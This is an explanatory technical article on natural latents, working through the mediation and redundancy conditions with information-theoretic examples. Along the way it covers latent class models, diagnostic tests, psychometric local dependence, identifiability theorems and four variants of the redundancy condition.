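# Natural Latents: The Mediation and Redundancy Conditions

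## Observables, latent variables and the two conditions

A natural latent is a variable that holds all the information that several observed variables have in common, and no other information. John Wentworth and David Lorell defined the idea in *Natural Latents: The Math* (2023) and restated the definition in a September 2025 paper. The definition starts from a joint probability distribution over the observed variables and sets two conditions on a hidden variable. The mediation condition requires the observed variables to be independent of one another given the hidden one. The redundancy condition requires that the hidden variable can be recovered from any one of the observed variables alone.

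*Natural Latents: The Concepts* (2024) illustrates the aim with a drawing exercise. Alice draws random purple and green lines on a sheet of paper. She copies the drawing, erases the purple lines from the copy, and sends it to Bob, who adds random purple lines of his own. Carol watches Alice draw and wants to predict Bob's picture. She should remember all the green lines, because forgetting any would make her predictions worse, but she can ignore Alice's purple lines, because they have no bearing on what Bob will draw. The green lines are "all and only" what the two pictures share, and the two conditions are a way of making that phrase exact.

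### Adding a latent to a fixed distribution

The observed variables, or observables, are X1, ..., Xn, and X denotes all of them together. Their joint distribution P(X) is fixed, so adding a latent variable cannot change it. A latent variable Λ is defined by a conditional distribution P(Λ | X), which gives the probability of each value of Λ for every possible setting of the observables. Multiplying P(X) by P(Λ | X) gives the full joint distribution, P(X, Λ) = P(X) · P(Λ | X), from which every other quantity, such as P(Λ) or P(X1 | Λ), can be computed.

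Sometimes the rule is deterministic. The average temperature of a gas, an example in *Natural Latents: The Math*, is a latent over the positions and velocities of the molecules and can be calculated from them. The rule can also involve chance. If the observables are many rolls of a die whose bias is unknown, the latent "bias" is the rule that takes a list of rolls and gives the posterior distribution over biases.

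Statisticians usually write such a model in the other direction, first drawing a bias from P(Λ) and then drawing rolls from P(X | Λ). Bayes' rule converts one description into the other, so defining a latent by P(Λ | X) implies nothing about causation. The advantage of this form is that it separates the choice of latent, which is entirely a choice of P(Λ | X), from P(X), which is fixed by the world or at least shared by everyone who predicts X correctly.

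Many variables count as latents, including a constant, a complete record of every observable, and the first observable with a random digit attached. Choosing among them requires a way to measure how much information one variable carries about another.

### Entropy, mutual information and divergence

All of the measures below are in bits, and one small example is enough to calculate most of them. Let X be a fair bit, and let Y equal X except that noise flips it with probability 0.1. The pairs (0,0) and (1,1) then have probability 0.45 each, and the pairs (0,1) and (1,0) have probability 0.05 each. Call this the noisy copy. (In examples with two observables, X and Y are the names of the observables themselves, and the rule that defines a latent is P(Λ | X, Y).)

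The entropy of a variable X is the average uncertainty about its value, H(X) = −Σ P(x) log₂ P(x). A fair bit has entropy −(½ log₂ ½ + ½ log₂ ½) = 1 bit. The entropy of a bit that equals 1 with probability p is usually written h(p). For example, h(0.1) = 0.1 × 3.322 + 0.9 × 0.152 = 0.469 bits. This bit is less uncertain than a fair one because always guessing 0 is right nine times in ten.

The conditional entropy H(Y|X) is the average uncertainty about Y that remains after learning X. In the noisy copy, Y differs from X with probability 0.1 whichever value X takes, so H(Y|X) = h(0.1) = 0.469 bits. H(Y|X) is zero exactly when Y is a function of X, and the redundancy condition relies on this.

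The mutual information I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X) is the amount by which knowing X reduces uncertainty about Y. For the noisy copy, it is 1 − 0.469 = 0.531 bits. Mutual information is symmetric, so knowing Y reduces uncertainty about X by the same amount, and it is zero only when X and Y are independent.

Conditional mutual information is the same drop for someone who already knows a third variable: I(X;Y|Λ) = H(Y|Λ) − H(Y|X,Λ). Knowing Λ can reduce the dependence between X and Y, but it can also create dependence. Suppose X and Y are independent fair coin flips and Λ records whether they match. Their mutual information is zero, but given Λ, either flip determines the other, so I(X;Y|Λ) = 1 − 0 = 1 bit. Adding detail to a latent therefore does not reliably remove dependence.

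The last measure compares two distributions over the same outcomes. The KL divergence (named after Kullback and Leibler) of Q from P is D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log₂ (P(x)/Q(x)). It is the expected number of extra bits needed to encode data from P with a code designed for Q, and it is zero only if P and Q are equal. Suppose someone treats the two bits of the noisy copy as independent, and so gives each of the four pairs probability 0.25. The expected number of extra bits is then 0.9 × log₂(0.45/0.25) + 0.1 × log₂(0.05/0.25) = 0.763 − 0.232 = 0.531. This equals the mutual information of the two bits, because mutual information is the KL divergence of the product P(X)P(Y) from the true joint distribution, and so measures the extra bits needed when X and Y are treated as independent.

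### Mediation and redundancy

For two observables, Λ meets the mediation condition when, for every value λ that can occur,

P(X1 = x1, X2 = x2 | Λ = λ) = P(X1 = x1 | Λ = λ) · P(X2 = x2 | Λ = λ)

for all x1 and x2. In the language of information, I(X1;X2|Λ) = 0. With n observables, the right-hand side becomes the product of all n factors P(Xj = xj | Λ = λ). This demands more than independence between each pair. If X3 records whether two fair coin flips X1 and X2 match, any two of the three variables are independent while any two of them fix the third, so a constant latent would pass every pairwise check and still fail the condition. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, call a latent that meets the condition a mediator, and their standard example is the die of unknown bias. Someone who knows the bias learns nothing about the next roll from the rolls before it.

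Λ meets the redundancy condition when there are functions f1 and f2 such that

Λ = f1(X1) = f2(X2) with probability 1,

or equivalently H(Λ|X1) = H(Λ|X2) = 0. With n observables there has to be a function fi for each of them, with Λ = fi(Xi) every time. Wentworth and Lorell's word for a latent of this kind is a redund. They illustrate it with a photograph of a bicycle that someone has cut into small patches: insofar as every patch shows the bicycle's colour, that colour is a redund over the patches.

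A natural latent is a latent that meets both conditions. Mediation ensures that Λ captures all the information X1 and X2 share, since they would otherwise still be dependent given Λ. Redundancy ensures that Λ captures only shared information, because a detail found in X1 alone could not be a function of X2. Either condition is easy to satisfy by itself, since the complete record of every observable is always a mediator and a constant is always a redund. Meeting both is harder because mediation sets a minimum on the information in Λ and redundancy sets a maximum.

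Real variables seldom satisfy either condition exactly, so each condition has an approximate form with an error measured in bits. For two observables, the mediation error is I(X1;X2|Λ), the dependence that remains between them given Λ. The redundancy error in the 2025 paper is the conditional entropy H(Λ|Xi), which must be below a small ε for every i.

The 2023 post called the redundancy condition "insensitivity". For many observables, it required that what the data reveal about Λ be insensitive to dropping any one of them. This is weaker than requiring that Λ be recoverable from any single observable, and the forms of the condition differ in other ways too. The formulas above are from the 2025 paper.

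### The shared bit and the noisy copy

Alice and Bob's pictures can be modeled with three independent fair bits, S, A and B. Let X = (S, A) be Alice's picture and Y = (S, B) be Bob's. S represents the green lines, and A and B represent the purple lines that each artist adds. We call this the shared-bit example.

The obvious candidate is Λ = S. Given S, only A remains uncertain in X and only B in Y. Those two bits are independent, so I(X;Y|S) = H(Y|S) − H(Y|X,S) = 1 − 1 = 0, and mediation holds exactly. S is the first component of both X and Y, so H(S|X) = H(S|Y) = 0, and redundancy also holds exactly. X and Y have 1 bit of mutual information (H(Y) − H(Y|X) = 2 − 1), and S, which has 1 bit of entropy, contains exactly the information they share.

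For the noisy copy, neither a constant latent nor Λ = X satisfies both conditions. A constant can be recovered from either observable, but conditioning on it changes nothing, so all 0.531 bits of dependence remain and mediation fails by that amount. If Λ = X, mediation holds exactly, because once X is known, Y has no remaining uncertainty about X to reduce. The latent can also be recovered from X, but someone who sees only Y remains uncertain about it by H(X|Y) = h(0.1) = 0.469 bits, so redundancy fails by that amount.

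A less obvious candidate is a hidden fair bit Λ of which X and Y are both imperfect copies, each flipped independently with probability 0.0528. X and Y then disagree one time in ten, so this model reproduces the noisy copy's four probabilities. The corresponding rule P(Λ | X, Y) gives Λ the common value with probability 0.997 if X and Y agree, and chooses Λ by a fair coin toss if they disagree. The hidden bit is an exact mediator, and its redundancy error is h(0.0528) = 0.298 bits for both X and Y.

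| Example | Latent Λ | Mediation error | Uncertainty about Λ given X | Uncertainty about Λ given Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared bit | constant | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Shared bit | S | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Shared bit | X = (S, A) | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Shared bit | (X, Y) | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Noisy copy | constant | 0.531 | 0 | 0 |
| Noisy copy | X | 0 | 0 | 0.469 |
| Noisy copy | hidden bit | 0 | 0.298 | 0.298 |

No choice of Λ gives a row of zeros for the noisy copy. For Λ to be an exact redund, f1(X) must equal f2(Y) with probability 1. All four pairs of values have positive probability, so f1(0) and f1(1) must each equal both f2(0) and f2(1). Λ is therefore a constant, which is not a mediator here. For any observables, if every combination of values is possible, the only exact redunds are constants, and a constant mediates only between independent observables. This is why *Natural Latents: The Math* describes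 probabilities of zero as "extremely load-bearing" in the exact case.

So two variables can share 0.531 bits of information without there being any variable that consists of exactly those bits. Mutual information is a number that exists for every pair of observables, whereas a natural latent is a variable that may not exist. An approximate natural latent can still exist. If the noise flipped Y once in a thousand times instead of once in ten, Λ = X would still be an exact mediator, and its redundancy error would fall to h(0.001), about 0.011 bits.

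### Two agents with the same predictions

Wentworth and Lorell's 2023 post presents the definition as an attempt to distil and generalise earlier results on natural abstraction (their name for the idea that different minds will settle on similar high-level concepts), with a proper treatment of approximation, which the earlier work lacked. One of the earliest motivations for the definition, according to *Minimal Motivation of Natural Latents* (2024), was a question about two agents who make the same predictions but explain them differently. The 2025 paper opens with the same question.

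*Why Care About Natural Latents?* (2024) describes Alice and Bob, who would offer nearly the same odds on any bet about a long series of numbers. Alice thinks of the numbers as rolls of one biased die. Bob uses a large neural network in which nothing is labelled "die" or "bias". Although they agree about the numbers, Bob's model may contain nothing that corresponds to the die's bias in Alice's model. Wentworth and Lorell trace this difficulty to the philosopher W. V. O. Quine, who popularised the point that models with identical predictions can have very different internal structures. They raise it for people from different cultures, for humans and AI systems, and for scientific concepts that have to remain usable when theories change.

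The noisy copy is a small example of the difficulty. Suppose Alice's latent is X itself, and she treats Y as an imperfect copy of it, while Bob's latent is the hidden bit, of which X and Y are both imperfect copies. Both models assign the same probabilities to the four combinations of X and Y, so no amount of data on X and Y could favour one model over the other. Yet Alice's latent is not a function of Bob's, because someone who knows only Bob's hidden bit still has 0.298 bits of uncertainty about X.

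Wentworth and Lorell asked when Alice can be sure that her latent is a function of Bob's, whichever latent Bob uses. They prove that this guarantee requires her latent to be a natural latent. They assume that the two agents agree on how to divide the world into observables and that each agent's latent is a mediator. They also assume that the agents agree on P(X), but this agreement has to cover only the observables in question. Alice and Bob may have learned from different sources and may disagree about everything else.

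## Mediation: the latent makes the observables independent

Wentworth and Lorell let Alice and Bob explain the world in any way they like, as long as each agent's latent is a mediator. This requirement is much older than natural latents. Social scientists have long assumed it and call it local independence, and philosophers of science call it screening off. Their experience is a good guide to how mediation fails and how little it establishes on its own.

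### The error in bits

If Λ is a mediator, the full distribution P(Λ, X) equals the product P(Λ) · ∏ P(Xi | Λ). If it is not, the product is a different distribution, which has the correct relation between Λ and each single observable but lacks the dependence that remains among the observables. The mediation error is the KL divergence of this product from the true distribution. Since P(Λ, X) = P(Λ) · P(X | Λ), the factor P(Λ) cancels inside the logarithm:

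D(P(Λ, X) ‖ P(Λ) ∏ P(Xi | Λ)) = E[log₂ P(X | Λ)] − Σ E[log₂ P(Xi | Λ)] = Σ H(Xi | Λ) − H(X | Λ).

Given Λ, recording the observables takes Σ H(Xi | Λ) bits on average with a separate code for each, and H(X | Λ) bits with one joint code. The error is the difference. With two observables, H(X | Λ) = H(X1 | Λ) + H(X2 | X1, Λ), so the error is H(X2 | Λ) − H(X2 | X1, Λ), which is I(X1;X2|Λ). With more than two, the error also includes dependence that can't be found by looking at pairs. For the two coin flips and the record of whether they match, a constant latent has an error of 3 − 2 = 1 bit.

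Pinsker's inequality converts an error in bits into a bound on errors in probability. If the KL divergence between two distributions is ε bits, the probabilities they give to any event differ by at most √(ε ln 2 / 2), or about 0.589√ε. Treating the observables as independent given Λ therefore changes the probability of any event by at most 0.019 if the error is 0.001 bits, 0.059 if it is 0.01 bits, and 0.186 if it is 0.1 bits. The bound can be fairly tight. A constant latent for the noisy copy has an error of 0.531 bits, which gives a bound of 0.429. The largest actual difference is 0.4, because X and Y agree with probability 0.9 but would agree with probability 0.5 if they were independent.

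These limits apply to the whole distribution, and the error is an average over the values of Λ. Suppose Λ has one value, with probability 0.01, given which X1 and X2 are identical fair bits, and they are independent given any other value. The error is only 0.01 bits, but when that rare value occurs, each observable determines the other.

### Local independence and screening off

Paul Lazarsfeld and Neil Henry (1968) illustrated local independence with a survey of 1,000 people about two journals, A and B. Of those who read A, 52% also read B, compared with 28% of those who don't read A. Among the 500 people with high education, 80% read A, 60% read B and 48% read both, which equals 80% × 60%. Among the 500 with low education, 20% read A, 20% read B and 4% read both, which equals 20% × 20%. The mutual information between reading A and reading B is 0.044 bits, but it is zero conditional on education.

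If nobody had asked about education, a sociologist could still have proposed a hidden variable with two values to explain the table. Latent class analysis does this, with a small number of classes as the values of Λ. In factor analysis, Λ is one or more numbers, and each observed score is a weighted sum of them plus its own noise. In item response theory, which psychologists use to design and score tests, Λ is usually an ability, and the chance of answering each question correctly depends on it. All three methods normally assume that the observables are independent given Λ.

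The philosopher Hans Reichenbach arrived at the same equation by studying causes. In *The Direction of Time* (1956), he proposed that if two events are correlated and neither causes the other, they have a common cause that "screens off" one from the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach's Common Cause Principle* (2020) works through his example of a travelling theatre troupe whose leading man and leading lady tend to fall ill on the same nights. They eat at the same restaurants, and the food is bad one night in ten. Each actor falls ill with probability 0.8 after bad food and 0.1 otherwise. Both are ill with probability 0.1 × 0.64 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.073, whereas independence would give 0.17² = 0.029. Given the state of the food, their illnesses are independent.

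Reichenbach also required the common cause to come first and make each event more likely, but mediation requires neither. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that if Λ screens off X1 from X2, the causal order could be X1 → Λ → X2, the reverse chain, or a fork from Λ to both. A mediator can therefore be a cause of the observables, an effect of one of them, or just a calculated quantity.

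### Three medical tests

Medical statisticians often use latent class models to estimate the accuracy of diagnostic tests when no reference test can establish who is ill. Suppose 20% of patients have a disease, and each of three tests is positive for 90% of the ill and 10% of the healthy. The tests err independently, so illness is an exact mediator. The probability that all three are positive is 0.2 × 0.9³ + 0.8 × 0.1³ = 0.1466.

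| Test results | Probability if ill | Probability if healthy | Overall probability | Probability of illness given the results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three positive | 0.729 | 0.001 | 0.1466 | 0.995 |
| Two particular tests positive | 0.081 | 0.009 | 0.0234 | 0.692 |
| One particular test positive | 0.009 | 0.081 | 0.0666 | 0.027 |
| None positive | 0.001 | 0.729 | 0.5834 | 0.0003 |

Each middle row stands for three patterns of results. The last column gives P(Λ | X), the rule that defines illness as a latent over the tests. The mediation error is 0.459 bits with a constant latent and zero with illness as the latent.

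Now suppose that tests 1 and 2 detect the same protein, so their results have a correlation of 0.5 among ill patients. Both tests then miss the disease in 5.5% of ill patients instead of 1%. Given that a patient is ill, the two tests share 0.112 bits of information. Since 20% of patients are ill, the mediation error of illness is 0.2 × 0.112 = 0.022 bits.

An analyst who sees only the test results cannot notice this. The eight patterns have seven free probabilities, and a model with two classes has seven parameters (the size of one class, and two rates for each test). The analyst can match all eight probabilities exactly by setting the share of ill patients to 18.7%, the detection rate of tests 1 and 2 to 95.6%, and the false-positive rate of test 3 to 11.3%, leaving the other rates unchanged. The class in this fitted model is an exact mediator and illness is only an approximate one, so an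 analyst who requires exact mediation ends up with a variable that differs slightly from the disease.

With a fourth test, the data can contradict the model, but it is still hard to identify which tests are correlated. Okkaoglu, Welton and Jones (2024), in *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models*, simulated 504,000 data sets in which tests 1 and 2 were correlated among the ill, and fitted a model that assumed local independence. They then compared the observed correlation of each pair of tests with the correlation the model implied. This check flagged the correct pair only 12.1% of the time. It flagged tests 3 and 4, which were independent given illness, 64.9% of the time. The fitted class probably moves towards whatever tests 1 and 2 have in common, and so accounts less well for the agreement between tests 3 and 4. The model also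 tended to overestimate the detection rates of the correlated tests and underestimate how common the disease was, which fits this explanation and matches the direction of the biases in the three-test example.

### How psychometricians find and handle local dependence

Questionnaires have the same problem whenever two questions overlap. A common check in item response theory is Yen's Q3. For each question, the analyst subtracts the score expected at a person's estimated ability from the score the person got, and then correlates these residuals between two questions. No single cut-off suits every questionnaire, because the values Q3 takes under perfect independence depend on the number of questions, the sample size and the number of possible answers. Analysts therefore often compare a pair's Q3 with the average for all pairs. In *Development and Psychometric Assessment of a Measurement Instrument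 for Functioning*, which concerns women with breast cancer, the worst pair had an adjusted Q3 of 0.703, above the cut-off of 0.30. The two questions were about numbness at rest and numbness during activity. The researchers judged them clinically related but conceptually distinct, so they did not treat either as redundant.

Where they do want a remedy, researchers have several:

- They can drop a question. In *Patterns of perceived barriers to medical care in older adults*, the researchers kept a question about medical advice by phone and dropped one about making appointments by phone.
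- They can merge the overlapping questions into a single "super-item", or testlet, as *Validation of the Dutch version of the Swallowing Quality-of-Life Questionnaire* describes. Dependence inside the testlet then no longer counts.
- They can let some observables remain dependent within each class. The researchers behind *Basic psychological need satisfaction profiles at work* did this for autonomy and competence, and for autonomy and relatedness. The fit improved substantially (the Bayesian information criterion, for which lower is better, fell from 1077 to 964), and the three classes of worker stayed essentially the same.

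The first two remedies change the observables, and the third gives up exact mediation for a latent that the researchers find meaningful.

Researchers can also add classes, and often do so by accident. *Detecting Conditional Dependence Using Flexible Bayesian Latent Class Analysis* warns that unmodelled dependence distorts the usual criteria for choosing the number of classes, and so tends to produce spurious ones. A spurious class may correspond to nothing the researcher meant to study, but it reduces the dependence among the answers, so local independence by itself gives no reason to reject it.

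### Every distribution has mediators

Adding enough classes always makes the observables independent given the latent. Suppes and Zanotti (1981), in *When Are Probabilistic Explanations Possible?*, proved that for any finite set of two-valued variables, a latent that makes them independent exists if and only if the variables have a joint distribution. If such a latent exists, averaging P(X | Λ) over the values of Λ produces a joint distribution. For the other direction, they construct a latent with a different value for each of the 2ⁿ possible combinations of the n observables. This latent determines every observable, so once its value is known, learning one observable gives no further information about the others. For the three tests, this latent has eight classes, one for each pattern of results. The same construction works for observables with more than two values.

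The theorem is nontrivial because some sets of pairwise correlations are inconsistent with any joint distribution. Suppose each pair among three two-valued variables agrees only a quarter of the time. In any actual triple, at least two of the variables must agree, so the three probabilities of agreement must add up to at least 1, but here they add up to 0.75. Suppes and Zanotti had in mind quantum mechanics, where such cases arise. Work on natural latents starts from a given joint distribution P(X), so a mediator always exists.

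Suppes and Zanotti stressed that the "artificial character" of their latent severely limits its scientific interest. In *Probabilistic Causality in Space and Time*, Suppes (1988) noted that each observable can have zero variance given the latent. The 1981 paper also describes a more useful kind of mediator. If two normally distributed variables have a correlation of, for example, 0.64, a third normal variable that has a correlation of √0.64 = 0.8 with each of them reduces their partial correlation to zero, since 0.64 − 0.8 × 0.8 = 0. This is a factor model with one factor, and neither observable is a function of the factor. Both this factor and the artificial latent satisfy the mediation condition, so the condition does not favor the more useful one.

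The same difficulty affects Reichenbach's principle. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, anyone can save the principle from a counterexample by supposing a hidden common cause in a larger probability space. To make it falsifiable, its defenders have to say more about what may count as a common cause.

Any n − 1 of n observables also form a trivial mediator, since only one observable remains uncertain. With two observables, either one alone is enough, as X was for the noisy copy. These mediators can have little in common. In the shared-bit example, X and Y are both mediators, but they share only S.

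A mediator can also carry irrelevant information. If N is a lottery number that has nothing to do with Λ or X, then P(X | Λ, N) = P(X | Λ), so the pair (Λ, N) mediates exactly as well as Λ. Private details of one observable do no harm either. For any function g(X1), the chain rule for mutual information gives

I(X1;X2|Λ) = I(g(X1);X2|Λ) + I(X1;X2|Λ, g(X1)).

Neither term on the right can be negative, so if Λ is an exact mediator, both are zero, and adding g(X1) to Λ leaves it a mediator. Mediation fails when the added information links the observables. In the shared-bit example, S is a mediator, but adding a record of whether A equals B produces an error of 1 bit.

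One response is to look for the smallest mediator, as the information theorist Aaron Wyner did when he measured how little information about X a mediator can contain. Statisticians have mostly restricted the form of the model instead.

### When data identify a latent class model

A model is identifiable if knowing P(X) exactly would determine its parameters. Two observables are generally too few to identify a model. For the noisy copy, let X be a hidden fair bit flipped with probability a, and let Y be the same bit flipped with probability b. The model reproduces the four probabilities whenever (1 − 2a)(1 − 2b) = 0.8. Both exact mediators already considered satisfy this equation (X has a = 0 and b = 0.1, and the hidden bit has a = b = 0.0528), as does a continuous range of models between them.

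A third observable changes the situation. The mathematician Joseph Kruskal proved the central theorem in the 1970s, and Allman, Matias and Rhodes (2009), in *Identifiability of parameters in latent structure models with many observed variables*, applied it to latent classes. Suppose there are r classes, all with positive probability. For each observable, write a matrix whose rows are its distributions in the r classes. The Kruskal rank of the matrix is the largest number I such that every set of I rows is linearly independent. If the ranks for the three observables satisfy

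I1 + I2 + I3 ≥ 2r + 2,

then P(X) determines the class sizes and all the distributions, except for the order in which the classes appear. For the medical tests, each matrix has the rows (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9), which are independent, so the ranks add up to 6, exactly what two classes require. A test that came out positive equally often among the ill and the healthy would have two identical rows and a rank of 1, and the condition would fail.

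Such failures need special coincidences among the parameters, so Allman and colleagues work with generic identifiability, which allows exceptions on a set of measure zero. By combining many observables into three groups and applying Kruskal's theorem to the groups, they show that 2⌈log₂ r⌉ + 1 yes/no items are enough for r classes. This rule gives three items for two classes and five for three or four classes. Having fewer parameters than free probabilities does not guarantee identifiability. A model with three classes and four yes/no items has 14 parameters and 15 free probabilities, but Leo Goodman found that the distributions it can produce form a set of only 13 dimensions, so infinitely many parameter settings lead to the same data. *Identifiability of Latent Class Models with Covariates* (2021) derives similar conditions for models with covariates.

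These theorems single out one mediator because their assumptions exclude most of the others. Allman and colleagues' result depends on assuming that the number of classes is known. Two classes and eight classes explain the three medical tests equally well, and only the decision to allow two rules out the artificial eight-class latent. The assumption of local independence matters just as much. When tests 1 and 2 detect the same protein, Kruskal's theorem still guarantees a unique two-class model, but that model is the fitted one with the wrong detection rates.

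Redundancy is a different kind of restriction. It does not limit the number of values Λ may have, and it concerns single cases, whereas identifiability concerns the parameters of a whole population. In the original medical example, P(X) determines how common the disease is and how often each test errs, so illness is identifiable. But a doctor with one test result for a patient still has on average 0.364 bits of uncertainty about whether the patient is ill, about half of the 0.722 bits before the test, so illness is far from being a redund. Identifiability also would not give Alice the guarantee she wants, because Bob may use any mediator, including one with eight classes.

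## Redundancy: the latent can be recovered from any one observable

A doctor who knows exactly how often a test errs still can't tell from one result whether the patient is ill. For illness to be a redund, each test would have to settle the question by itself, since a redund has to satisfy

Λ = fi(Xi) for every i, with probability 1.

The functions fi can differ, since one observable might be a photograph and another a written description, but their outputs have to agree, which constrains the observables. A comment under Wentworth and Lorell's 2023 post gives the example of a gas at equilibrium. If one small chunk of the gas yields a temperature of 10°C, there must be almost no chance that another chunk yields 20°C.

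### What the condition excludes

An exact redund contains nothing that is private to one observable. Let g(Λ) be any part of Λ that is independent of X2. Because X2 gives no information about this part,

H(g(Λ)) = H(g(Λ)|X2) ≤ H(Λ|X2).

If Λ is an exact redund, the right-hand side is zero and g(Λ) is constant. If the redundancy error is at most ε, the private part has at most ε bits of entropy. In the shared-bit example, the 1 bit of error for Λ = X is the entropy of Alice's purple lines A, which are independent of Bob's picture.

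The condition also excludes information that the observables share only in part, so Λ = X fails for the noisy copy, even though someone who sees Y can guess X correctly nine times in ten. Wentworth and Lorell wrote in 2023 that a mediator has to include everything the observables share, "even partially", whereas a redund can include only what they fully share. The noisy copy has no exact natural latent because its observables share information only partially.

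Some information can be recovered only from several observables together. Let X1 and X2 be independent fair bits, and let Λ be their exclusive-or, which is 1 if the bits differ and 0 if they match. The two bits together determine Λ, so H(Λ|X1,X2) = 0. But given only X1, Λ is still equally likely to be 0 or 1, so H(Λ|X1) = 1 bit, and H(Λ|X2) = 1 bit for the same reason. That is the entire entropy of Λ, so its redundancy error is as large as it could be, even though Λ is a function of the observables. Researchers who work on partial information decomposition call this kind of information synergy.

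### Redundancy alone asks for too little

Any function of a redund is also a redund, because if Λ = fi(Xi), then g(Λ) = g(fi(Xi)). The same holds for approximate redunds, since H(g(Λ)|Xi) ≤ H(Λ|Xi) means that discarding information never increases the error. Discarding all of it leaves a constant, which has zero error for any observables.

For two chunks of gas, a bit that records whether the temperature is above 50°C is a redund (ignoring temperatures very close to the threshold), and so is a bit for 100°C. Neither bit makes the chunks independent, since two chunks that are both above 50°C still have the same temperature. The pair of bits is also a redund, because each chunk determines both. Adding more thresholds would bring the latent closer to the temperature itself. Redundancy allows these additions, but only mediation requires them.

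### Four versions of the condition

Wentworth and Lorell have used four versions of redundancy in different places. Under strong redundancy, any one observable has to be enough. Under weak redundancy, any set that leaves out just one observable has to be enough. In the deterministic versions, "enough" means that the chosen observables determine Λ. In the stochastic versions, it means that they reveal as much about Λ as the full set would, even if Λ remains uncertain. With X−i for all the observables except Xi, the errors are:

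| Version | Stochastic error | Deterministic error |
|---|---|---|
| Strong (any one observable) | I(Λ; X−i ∣ Xi) | H(Λ ∣ Xi) |
| Weak (all but one) | I(Λ; Xi ∣ X−i) | H(Λ ∣ X−i) |

The error must be at most ε for every i, and zero in the exact case. With two observables, leaving one out means keeping only the other, so strong and weak redundancy are the same condition.

The link between the columns is easiest to see with two observables:

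H(Λ|X1) = I(Λ;X2|X1) + H(Λ|X1,X2).

The uncertainty about Λ given X1 is the sum of the part that X2 would remove and the part that would remain even if X2 were known. For the hidden bit in the noisy copy, 0.298 = 0.171 + 0.127. The second part is noise in the latent itself, mostly from the coin toss that sets Λ when X and Y disagree.

With n observables, H(Λ|Xi) = I(Λ;X−i|Xi) + H(Λ|X), and H(Λ|X−i) = I(Λ;Xi|X−i) + H(Λ|X). None of these terms can be negative, so a latent that meets a deterministic version to within ε also meets the stochastic version in the same row to within ε. The converse fails if H(Λ|X) is large. A coin flip unrelated to the observables has a stochastic error of zero, because no observable says anything about it, but its deterministic error is 1 bit. (Whether someone can always replace a noisy natural latent with a noise-free one is a harder question. A notice on *(∃ Stochastic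 Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* reports that the original proof had an invalid step and that a new proof came a year later.)

Strong redundancy implies weak redundancy. Take any i and any other observable Xj. Since Xj belongs to X−i, and extra data can't increase conditional entropy,

H(Λ|X−i) ≤ H(Λ|Xj).

This proves the deterministic case. Subtracting H(Λ|X) from both sides gives I(Λ;Xi|X−i) ≤ I(Λ;X−j|Xj), which proves the stochastic case. Strong deterministic redundancy therefore implies the other three versions, and each of them implies weak stochastic redundancy.

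Strong stochastic and weak deterministic redundancy do not imply each other. The unrelated coin flip has only the former. For a latent that has only the latter, let S and R be independent random digits from 0 to 2, and let

X1 = R, X2 = R + S, X3 = R + 2S,

where the count returns to 0 after 2. Any two of the observables determine S (for example, X2 − X1 = S), so all the weak errors are zero. But each observable by itself is equally likely to be 0, 1 or 2 whatever S is, so the strong errors are log₂ 3 = 1.585 bits, the whole entropy of S. With three or more observables, then, weak redundancy can admit information that exists only in combinations. It still excludes the exclusive-or of all n bits, which is a coin toss to anyone who has seen only n − 1 of them.

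A deterministic error also limits how often the best guess of Λ from one observable is wrong. Low conditional entropy does mean that some function of the observable equals Λ with high probability, which *(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents* leaves open in a footnote. Suppose the best guess given X1 = x1 is right with probability p. No value of Λ is then more probable than p, so the remaining entropy is at least log₂(1/p), which is at least 1.44(1 − p). Averaging over x1, the best guess is wrong with probability at most 0.69 × H(Λ|X1), or 7% for an error of 0.1 bits. However, a guess that is almost always right does not guarantee a small error. If Λ equals f(X1) except that once in a thousand times it is a random string of 1,000 bits, f is right 99.9% of the time, but the error is slightly more than 1 bit.

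### A bicycle's colour from small patches

Wentworth and Lorell's September 2025 paper uses a bicycle photograph to illustrate strong redundancy, where the colour must be readable from any one patch. Their March 2025 draft uses the same photograph to illustrate weak redundancy, where the colour only has to remain readable when one or a few pixels are hidden.

A real photograph would usually fail the strong version, because some patches show only road, sky or tyre. Suppose the bicycle is equally likely to be red or blue, and the photograph has 20 patches. Each patch independently has a 50% chance of showing part of the painted frame, which reveals the colour, and otherwise gives no information about it. One patch leaves 0.5 bits of uncertainty on average. Nineteen patches leave the colour unknown only if none of them shows paint, which happens in about two in a million photographs, so the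 weak error is about 0.000002 bits.

A single uninformative patch breaks the strong version. If the camera is on a tripod and the top left patch is always sky, that patch leaves the full 1 bit of uncertainty about the colour, however clear the others are. The weak version still holds as long as at least two patches always show the paint. If only one patch ever does, the weak version fails too, because the colour can't be recovered without that patch. And if the front of the frame is red and the back is blue, different patches show different colours, so there is no single colour to recover from all of them.

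### Why the authors moved from weak to strong

The weak version suits latents that no single observation could reveal. One roll of a die gives little information about its bias, but 999 rolls give nearly as much as 1,000. A reader of Wentworth and Lorell's 2023 post asked whether redundancy rules out statistical generalisations, such as that women tend to be nicer than men, since nobody could derive them from meeting one woman and one man. The answer was that the weak version allows them. In a large sample, the average niceness of each sex barely changes if any one person is left out. The strongest version would require each person to reveal the latent, so it would allow only something like universal generalisations.

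The weak version is also exactly what the translation problem requires when there are many observables. Any n − 1 of the observables form a mediator, so Bob can use X−i as his latent. Alice can therefore guarantee translation only if her latent is a function of X−i for every i. *Minimal Motivation of Natural Latents* makes this argument, and the March 2025 draft gives a version that allows noise. Neither argument shows that Alice needs her latent to be recoverable from a single observable.

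A latent can be numerically stable and still fail weak redundancy. Wentworth and Lorell warn that the average frequencies in a series of die rolls fail the condition, even though dropping one roll barely changes them. The exact frequencies and all the rolls but one together determine the missing roll. For 1,000 flips of a coin, with every bias equally likely beforehand, the exact number of heads has a weak error of about 0.72 bits, while the bias has a stochastic weak error of about 0.0007 bits.

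The drawback of the weak version is that it leads to poor error bounds. *Calculating Natural Latents via Resampling* contains a test case with 24 noisy measurements of a quantity θ, in which θ has variance 1 and the noise has variance 0.25. The precision with which someone knows θ (one divided by the variance) starts at 1 and rises by 4 with each measurement. It is 5 after one measurement, 93 after 23 and 97 after all 24. The stochastic errors are therefore

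strong: ½ log₂(97/5) = 2.14 bits; weak: ½ log₂(97/93) = 0.030 bits.

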